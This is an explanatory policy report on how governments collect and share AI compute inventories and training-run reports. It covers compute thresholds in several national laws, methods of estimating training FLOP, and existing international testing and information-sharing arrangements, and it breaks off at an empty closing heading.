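# Sharing AI compute data and training-run reports between governments, and which decisions stay national

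## Compute, training runs and the question of who decides

Compute reporting is a form of AI regulation in which companies tell a government how much computing power they have or what they have trained with it. It applies to companies that develop large AI models or rent out the chips used to develop them. Some governments already require such reports. Governments could also share the reports with one another, and several proposals for international AI agreements depend on this. If they do, an office that collects and checks reports from many countries may end up with a say in what those countries allow.

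### Training runs and the chips behind them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run finds useful values for those weights. Chips run the model on a batch of examples, calculate the error in its output, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. They repeat this with new batches, covering billions or trillions of examples. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power for one leading run costs about $500 million.

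Simple arithmetic explains why developers need so many chips. The unit of training work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Alone it would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Twenty thousand such chips, working in parallel and never idling, would need 58 days. In general:

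C = N × p × u × t

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, p the operations per second each chip can perform, u the share of that speed the chips achieve, and t the running time in seconds. In practice u is well below one because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, so a real run takes longer than the calculation above suggests. Putting the chips in one place with fast links between them reduces this waiting.

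The formula helps separate two kinds of information that a government might ask for. Compute data describe hardware: the number, type and location of chips, and who owns and uses them. These data supply N and p, which limit what an owner could train in a given time. A training-run report describes a single planned, current or finished run and supplies C. An inventory would not show whether the owner of 100,000 chips was training one huge model, answering chatbot queries or renting the chips to a thousand customers. A report of a run, however, is hard to check without an inventory. With both, an official can at least work out whether the declared chips could have done the declared work in the declared time.

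### The case for counting compute, and the case against

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes or steals them, they are easy to copy and no government can be sure who has them. The paper cites the failed American attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are a fourth input, but officials have no good unit for comparing them, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may track them.

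Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that one cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Very few firms can make such chips. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development.

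Counting still has limits. An owner can put a data centre underground, and satellite images do not show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. Most AI developers rent their chips, so knowing who owns them often reveals little about who is training what.

The harder objection concerns laws that treat a run's FLOP total as a sign of what the finished model can do. These laws set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a US order that is no longer in force. Other things being equal, more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but other things, such as algorithms, change quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms: developers need less compute for the same capability,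 or they get more capability from the same compute.

Estimates of the first effect vary widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a factor of about 3 a year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. After two years at a factor of 3, a developer would need only about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the capability that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP originally marked. At a factor of 60, fewer than 3 × 10^22 FLOP would be enough. The first case calls for a routine revision of the threshold, while in the second the threshold is no longer much use for identifying that level of capability. As an example of the general effect, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 does better on a range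 of tests.

Compute spent after training is a further problem. Developers can get more from a finished model without new training by having it reason at greater length, or produce many answers and choose among them. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass takes perhaps 10^24 if it may work longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might therefore match those above it. It adds that the gains level off, and that a GPT-4-class model given 100,000 times the usual compute per answer may be unable to use most of it. As one remedy, it considers a second, lower threshold for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit from long reasoning.

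These objections weaken the case for measuring FLOP totals more than the case for counting chips. Researchers need compute for experiments to find better algorithms, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. A developer that trains a strong model with a modest final run will therefore probably still own or rent a great many chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and only a few to run a copy, so an inventory of large data centres will not show who is running a stolen one. Ansari concludes that training thresholds still work as a first filter but cannot be the only basis for a regulatory system, and the evidence supports that. Somebody must therefore keep revising the threshold. The right to revise it is a real power because it determines which companies must report.

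### Four steps from report to action

Between a company's computer room and a government's order to stop lie four separate steps:

1. A company reports to the national authority, the government office that receives reports under its own country's law.
2. Governments exchange reports, or summaries of them, directly or through a common office.
3. Someone verifies the reports, which means checking them by methods that do not depend on the reporter's word.
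4. Someone acts on the result: demands more tests, fines the company, halts the run, or decides to leave it alone.

Sharing reports, verifying them and enforcing rules are separate steps that are easy to confuse. Two governments can exchange false reports in good faith if neither has checked what its companies wrote. Similarly, the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight. Verifying a report does not oblige anyone to act on the findings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers self-reporting and verification and leaves enforcement out of its scope.

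So a state can take part in the first three steps and keep the fourth for itself. Suppose a government lets foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre and compare its power records with a developer's report. The inspectors find that the run used three times the declared compute, and they inform every participating state. The host government still decides whether to fine the developer, halt the run or do nothing, even if others complain.

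How far these steps stay separate depends on the design. The UN board describes one scheme in which a developer notifies its own government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notification before granting access. If the international body receives the notifications and can decline to register one, it can prevent a run, and steps three and four have merged. The board's brief notes that such a system could support licensing. In the regime Barnett considers, by contrast, states agree in advance to prohibit runs above a threshold, apply the ban at home, and accept international checks. A state in that regime makes its main decision when it signs. After a later finding by inspectors, it must choose between complying and breaking its word.

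### Decision rights, delegation and pooling

Three terms describe who holds the fourth step. A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular choice. In a block of flats, for example, each owner, not her neighbours, may decide whether to replace her own kitchen. Delegation means that states give a decision or a task to an international body that acts for them, as the owners might hire a managing agent and let the agent pick the plumber. Pooling means that states decide jointly by a vote that can bind a state that voted against, as when the owners vote for a new roof and an owner who voted no must still pay her share.

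Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, complain that scholars often conflate delegation and pooling. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, explain delegation as a way to reduce the burden of cooperating, which grows as an organisation takes on more members and subjects. Pooling, they argue, depends on whether states keep or give up the national veto. The difference matters for AI reports because a government might pay an office to sort thousands of them and still refuse any vote that could stop a training run on its territory.

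States can also delegate some functions without delegating others. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, list setting the agenda, making final decisions and monitoring compliance as functions that states may give to an independent body. An office could therefore monitor compliance without making final decisions. Some delegation would not make an AI agreement unusual. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found it in almost half of the international agreements in a large sample from the United Nations Treaty Series. However, that figure is weaker evidence for a reporting office than it looks, because states most often delegated dispute settlement.

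### Two opposing worries

Without an exchange, each government sees only part of what crosses its borders. A developer may have its headquarters in one country and rent chips in a second from a company based in a third. Depending on the laws involved, the first government may know only about the model and the second only about the data centre. The UN board lists renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around some forms of hardware monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that is alone in taking care over its AI systems will weaken its own industry and may still face the same hazards from other states' systems. An exchange would narrow the gaps in what governments know but not close them, since governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips at military sites, as Barnett expects some to do.

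The worry about an exchange is that its technical office may gradually acquire power that no one voted to give it. Political scientists use the term spillover for the general process in which cooperation on one task creates pressure to cooperate on others or to strengthen the common body. It could start small. The office would need a common definition of a training run, then a rule for which reports deserve a second look, then a practice of asking governments to explain discrepancies. Each choice seems technical, but together they shape what governments pay attention to. Concentrating the data is also a concern. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator holding such reports would have great insight into the state of frontier AI and would attract commercial and foreign spies.

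Calling the office "technical" in its charter may do little to stop it from becoming an actor in its own right. *Member-dominated international organizations as actors* argues that international organisations become such actors, whatever their formal design, once they have both the capability to act and autonomy. They gain the capability when members pool resources, such as the right to regulate an activity or to manage common funds, and authorise the organisation to use them. They have autonomy when they affect the decisions taken in their name. By that test, an office that only sorts and compares reports lacks the capability to act, because its members have given it nothing to regulate with. Member governments could supply that capability later without rewriting the charter, for instance by agreeing to cut off chip sales to any country in which the office finds an unreported run.

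## What national laws require companies to report

Governments can share only the information they have, and most have less information about compute than their thresholds suggest. Several laws use the amount of training compute to decide which developers must give the government safety plans and incident reports. Among the laws in this table, only the European Union's AI Act requires developers to report their total training compute.

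| Law | Status in December 2026 | What triggers the duty | What the company reports, and to whom | Does it report a training total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against model developers since 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; technical documentation on request | Yes, to two significant figures |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and model reports; incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | No |
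| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Published safety framework; incidents within 72 hours to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | Results of risk assessment and risk management, to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Not a listed item |
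| China, generative AI measures | In force since 15 August 2023 | Offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the Cyberspace Administration | Not in the published measures |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties fall on the "provider", the company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

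The Act imposes a heavier duty above 10^25 FLOP, where it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 52* page.

Because of that last condition, many notices are forecasts. Developers allocate chips well before a large run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold. A developer with a lower estimate must keep tracking compute during training and afterwards. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also place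 the notice at the point when a developer commits resources to the run. They add that developers need clearer guidance on how certain they must be that a run will cross the threshold.

The notice must state the total compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the developer estimated it. The guidelines do not list the number of chips or the location of the data centre as required contents. A developer may attach arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite the total, and the Commission decides whether to accept them. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, so other governments can learn which models are on it without any data exchange. The list need not include the compute figures.

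Developers must keep technical documentation that contains much more detail. The *Model Documentation Form* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. It separates what the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees these models, may see from what member states' authorities may see.

| Item | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only |
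| Training time | Days elapsed, plus days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Model size | Number of parameters, to two significant figures | A range, the highest being above one trillion |
| Training data | Amount, to two significant figures | Amount, to one significant figure |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |

The coarser compute figures that this form gives national authorities limit what governments can share with each other. A French or Polish ministry relying on the form could not tell a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 4 × 10^26, so only the European Commission could share the precise figure.

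Under the code's *Transparency Chapter* (Future of Life Institute edition), companies give documentation to the EU's AI Office only on request. Each request must state its purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs for its work at the time. Companies keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market. Recipients must protect trade secrets, and a separate rule limits what the Commission may pass to governments outside the EU.

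The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Compute does not appear among the subjects of either set.

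The EU can hold precise compute figures, but at present companies calculate them themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

The set of models behind those figures may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission nevertheless listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the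 threshold would spare smaller developers some work, but it would also reduce the number of models for which any government routinely receives a compute figure.

The EU AI Act leaves a temporary gap for older models. Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### Compute as a gate

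California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (in which a model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones). This definition determines who has duties under the law, but none of the documents the law requires has to state the number of operations used.

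Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report covering the model's release date, intended uses and risk assessment results. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

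The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, although the office may send them to the federal government. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. An official reading the file could tell that the developer considers its model to be above 10^26 operations, but not whether the true figure was 1.1 × 10^26 or 10^27.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's definitions, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires large developers to register with the new office. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. A company covered by all three states' laws might send several reports about one incident without telling any state how much compute it used.

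South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without going back to the legislature. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain arrangements for responding to accidents, and submit the results to the ministry. The Act does not list the compute total as something they must submit, though officials might well need it to determine whether a company has these duties.

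China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. They exempt models that a company develops without offering such a service, so a very large model that a Chinese company trained and used only in-house would fall outside them. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. An earlier regulation requires the provider to file within ten working days of starting the service, giving its own details, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment. During inspections a company must also explain the source, scale and types of its training data. The Cyberspace Administration may learn about hardware in the process, but the published measures set no compute threshold.

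Laws with a compute threshold rely on developers to calculate their own compute, so a developer that undercounts and falls below the threshold never appears in the government's records. The AI Act partly addresses this weakness by allowing the Commission to designate a model that a company failed to notify, but the Commission must first find out that the model exists.

### Washington's abandoned reports

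The United States once planned to collect far more. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations were to report on planned and current training, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of large computing clusters were to report each cluster's location and computing power.

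In September 2024, after testing a survey on companies earlier that year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, whether current or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

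A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented chips to train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Together, the two rules would have given the US government information about planned training runs and cluster locations, and some information about who was renting which chips. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the quarterly reporting requirement.

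The US government now relies on voluntary agreements. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before and after release. The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials may learn more about danger from such tests than from a FLOP total, but the tests do not produce a record of training runs, and Avcıoğlu does not mention compute figures when describing the agreements.

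The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill before Congress that its sponsors introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. These duties would depend on what a system can do, and Saxena's list of them does not mention a compute total. The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, said the bill would bring the subject matter of the California, New York and Illinois laws under federal control.

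Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, widen incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects safety bills to advance under the new Democratic majorities but calls their scope and timing uncertain because the president is a Republican. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January has to start again. No federal law currently gives the US government a regular series of training totals that it could share with another government.

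### Two ways to count

A developer that has to report total compute can estimate it from the hardware it used or from the model's architecture. The Commission's guidelines describe both methods and allow any other that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent.

A company can calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips (N), their peak speed (p), utilisation (u) and running time (t). Calculating it from the model instead requires the number of parameters, or weights (P), and the number of tokens in the training data (D). A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.

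C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much work, adding another 4. The approximation suits large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

Take a hypothetical dense model with 10^12 parameters and 2.17 × 10^13 training tokens:

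C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 2.17 × 10^13 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

Now suppose the developer trained it on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 75 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Seventy-five days are 6.48 million seconds, so:

C = 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.48 × 10^6 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The agreement depends on the assumed 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer had assumed 30 per cent, the result would be 9.7 × 10^25, below the threshold that California, New York and South Korea use. Utilisation varies during a run, and an outsider cannot determine it from a list of chips. The Commission's 30 per cent tolerance can also leave it unclear whether a run crosses the threshold, because an estimate of 1.3 × 10^26 is compatible with anything from 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26.

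This case also shows why the Commerce Department wanted reports on both runs and clusters. The 50,000 chips could perform at most 5 × 10^19 operations a second, half the threshold for clusters, so their owner would not have had to report them. The developer would still have had to report the run.

Someone other than the developer can roughly recalculate a model's training compute from the hardware entries in the EU form. The form's sample entry for training time lists 4 × 10^5 chip-days on Nvidia A100s and 2 × 10^5 on the faster H100s. At the chip speeds and 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission uses in its worked examples, the total is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

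### What the counting rules change

The total so far covers the main run of one dense model. Changing one assumption at a time, while keeping 10^12 parameters and 2.17 × 10^13 tokens, gives very different totals.

| Case | Assumption | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, main run only | Every parameter works on every token | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Sparse model, main run only | A tenth of the parameters work on each token | 1.3 × 10^25 |
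| Dense model with later training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 30 per cent | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Dense model with private synthetic data | A quarter of the tokens are synthetic, with ten generated for each one kept | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| The same synthetic data, made public | The Commission's guidelines allow the developer to leave out the cost of generating it | 1.3 × 10^26 |

Many recent models are sparse, meaning that they send each token through only part of the network. The number of operations the chips perform therefore depends on the active parameters, those used for each token. In this example, an official who applied the simple formula to the total number of parameters would overestimate the run's compute tenfold and wrongly conclude that the model falls under the Californian law.

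Synthetic data are training examples that an AI model has generated. Producing a token takes only the prediction step, about 2 operations per parameter. In the table's fourth case, the developer generates 5.4 × 10^13 synthetic tokens with a model of the same size and keeps a tenth of them. The generation takes 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as the main run. The Commission counts both the discarded and the kept examples because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. It excludes publicly available synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish them from other public text. The totals for two identical models can therefore differ by a factor of almost two if only one company published its synthetic data.

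Distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, opens a wider gap. Suppose the hypothetical model generates 2 × 10^12 tokens for a student with 10^11 parameters. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24. The student's total of 5.2 × 10^24 is well below the EU threshold, because the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. This rule avoids counting one large run again for every small model derived from it. But a student can gain much of the larger model's ability, which the notice system was built to detect.

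The guidelines also exclude safety testing, failed experiments with synthetic data, and exploratory research that produces only knowledge. A large share of an AI company's compute may therefore not count toward any model's total.

By contrast, if a developer combines the weights of several models into one, the guidelines count the total compute used to build all of them.

### Energy reports as compute data

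None of the AI laws above produces a regular inventory of chips, but some energy rules come closer. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report every year to a European database. They report each centre's location, owner and operator, installed power, electricity and water use, and general measures of server and storage capacity. Data centres for defence and civil protection are exempt, and the public sees only aggregated figures.

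The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough that the database should include almost any single civilian site in the EU that could, within a year, train a model large enough to require notice under the AI Act. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 chips need 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a site at the threshold could run about 400. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, 400 chips would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, half the amount that triggers a notice. More efficient chips would perform more computation on the same power.

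The United States has no equivalent in force, but two members of Congress have proposed one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to send yearly environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. By the same arithmetic, a site just below the threshold could hold almost 40,000 chips and pass 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half months. Although the bill would suit its environmental purpose, it would miss sites that matter for AI safety.

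A site's power figures are an even weaker guide to its use than a chip inventory. The EU's energy database does not record how many AI chips a site contains or who rents them, and the AI Act's documentation form has no field for the data centre where a run took place. Officials with both sets of records would have to guess which runs took place at which sites.

### Which fields could be compared

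Names are the easiest information for governments to compare first. Developers in the EU, California and New York have to identify themselves and their models, and Chinese filings include the names of the provider and the service. Governments could use these entries to find, for example, a model that a company registered in one place but did not declare in another. Release dates would help, though a company may launch the same model on different days in different markets, sometimes under different names.

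A yes-or-no entry for whether training exceeded 10^26 operations is also possible. California, New York and South Korea already use that threshold, and the EU could derive an answer from its own totals. The answers would agree for models far above or below the threshold but might differ for models near it. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications but not synthetic data, so the developer in the fourth case of the table might report 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to the EU and argue to California that its total was 1.3 × 10^26. Both totals exceed the threshold, but if the main run had taken only 9 × 10^25, the same disagreement would decide whether California's law applied.

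Governments cannot compare exact totals, parameter counts, chip-days or the energy used in a run across countries today, because only the EU requires companies to document them. Even within the EU, energy figures may not be comparable between companies, because the documentation form leaves each developer to describe its own method of measurement. According to LexisNexis, the Commission has put its work on energy reporting aside for now.

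Incident reports are hard to compare because each law defines incidents differently. A critical safety incident in California is not necessarily a serious incident under the AI Act, and a report due in 72 hours will contain more guesses than one due in 15 days. Officials could match two accounts of the same event by company and date, but a count of incidents per country would mostly reflect what each law includes. Safety frameworks are even harder to compare because they are long documents in which each company sets its own risk categories and tests, so comparing two of them requires an expert and can't be done with a database.

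To recalculate compute totals under their own rules, governments would need the numbers that go into the formulas. The EU's form already covers training tokens and days of use for each type of chip, but for model size it has only the total number of parameters. Without the number of parameters active on each token, an official in another country checking a sparse model with the simple formula would get the wrong answer, by a factor of ten in the example above.

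## What governments already tell each other

The European Commission receives training compute totals that no other government routinely collects. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement that adequately protects it. Without such an arrangement, the compute figure in a developer's notice stays inside the EU unless the developer publishes it.

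No arrangement under Article 78(5) appears to be public. One could exist without an announcement, although companies that hand over trade secrets would surely want to know who else may read them. *Recital 167* of the Act gives the reasoning behind its confidentiality rules. Under it, everyone who applies the Act should protect trade secrets, intellectual property, national security and the integrity of legal proceedings. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. The Act does not bind a regulator in Tokyo or Ottawa, so the arrangement would have to settle what that regulator could do with a compute figure, such as whether it could open an investigation based on it.

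The word "regulatory" may also exclude some of the offices that know most about frontier models, because they are testing institutes with no power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A cautious lawyer in Brussels might conclude that it does not qualify and that the Commission would have to deal with another part of the British government.

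An agreement with Singapore shows what the EU has been willing to exchange so far. The European Commission and Singapore's digital ministry signed it in November 2024, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). Under the agreement, the EU's AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute will exchange information and best practices on the safety of general-purpose models, test models together, develop benchmarks, and cooperate on standards and research. The Commission calls the document an administrative arrangement and lists the same subjects, none of which is confidential company data. The AI Office had no developers' notices to share at the time, because the AI Act's duties for these models began only in August 2025. Singapore's institute can learn from the AI Office how to test a model, but the published terms don't entitle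 it to the FLOP figure in the developer's notice for that model.

### What the testing institutes exchange

Members of the main international network of such institutes also share mostly test methods. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a December 2025 announcement by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. China is not a member. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego a year later, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

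The members run some tests jointly. Their third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human supervision. According to the European Commission, whose AI Office contributed, the testers focused on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are hard to test consistently because two institutes can set the same task and get different results if one allows more attempts or supplies better software tools. By comparing their procedures, the institutes can find out whether the model or the set-up explains the difference.

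The network published the results, so any government may use them freely and the members need no confidentiality rules for them. A training-run report is harder to share because it would give a competitor a good idea of how much a developer had spent on a model and when to expect the next one.

Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work. She planned to publish best practice on evaluating models at the institutes' next meeting, in July.

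Britain has also made agreements with individual countries. Its 2024 memorandum with the United States provided for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and the two institutes intended to look into exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Under a May 2026 memorandum with Australia, the two countries' institutes share research findings and information on what frontier models can do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

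A statement with Norway, dated 12 November 2026, is more specific about which bodies would talk to each other. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, are to share best practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The two countries' cyber security agencies would handle the cyber part. The statement also covers compute, but as industrial policy. The ministers want to explore secure commercial hosting for national computing facilities and trials of new chips. The two countries would cooperate on building and using data centres, but neither government would learn from this who trains what in them.

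Governments usually word memoranda and statements of intent to avoid creating legal duties. The British and Norwegian ministers committed only to "explore collaboration" in a list of potential areas, so neither government can insist on receiving anything. That may be enough for test methods, which contain few secrets and which both sides gain from sharing. A government that had promised its companies confidentiality would probably want firmer terms before sending their reports abroad.

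Britain's agreement with Canada comes closest to covering secret information. The two governments renewed a 2024 partnership in October 2026 and promised better information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Intelligence services customarily expect a partner to ask before passing on their material, so a report sent through these channels would carry tighter conditions than a note on testing. The agreement does not define "sensitive reporting", which could include an assessment of a foreign laboratory, a warning of a cyberattack or, conceivably, the details of a training run. The two governments also plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities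 and emerging risks.

An institute can only tell its partners what developers and their governments have let it see. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recalls reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute relayed Anthropic's statement that only organisations in the United States could use its Mythos 5.1 model.

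In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An exchange of compute reports would have the same weakness on a larger scale. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of global AI computing power, according to Reuters. If the United States joined an exchange and later stopped contributing, the other members would no longer receive data on much of the world's AI hardware.

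Governments get some information because companies publish it. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, developers can answer a voluntary questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks. The OECD, an economic research and standards organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the scheme and publishes the answers. It also works on statistics of AI computing capacity by country. Any government may use this material freely, but it is not a record of individual training runs.

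### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

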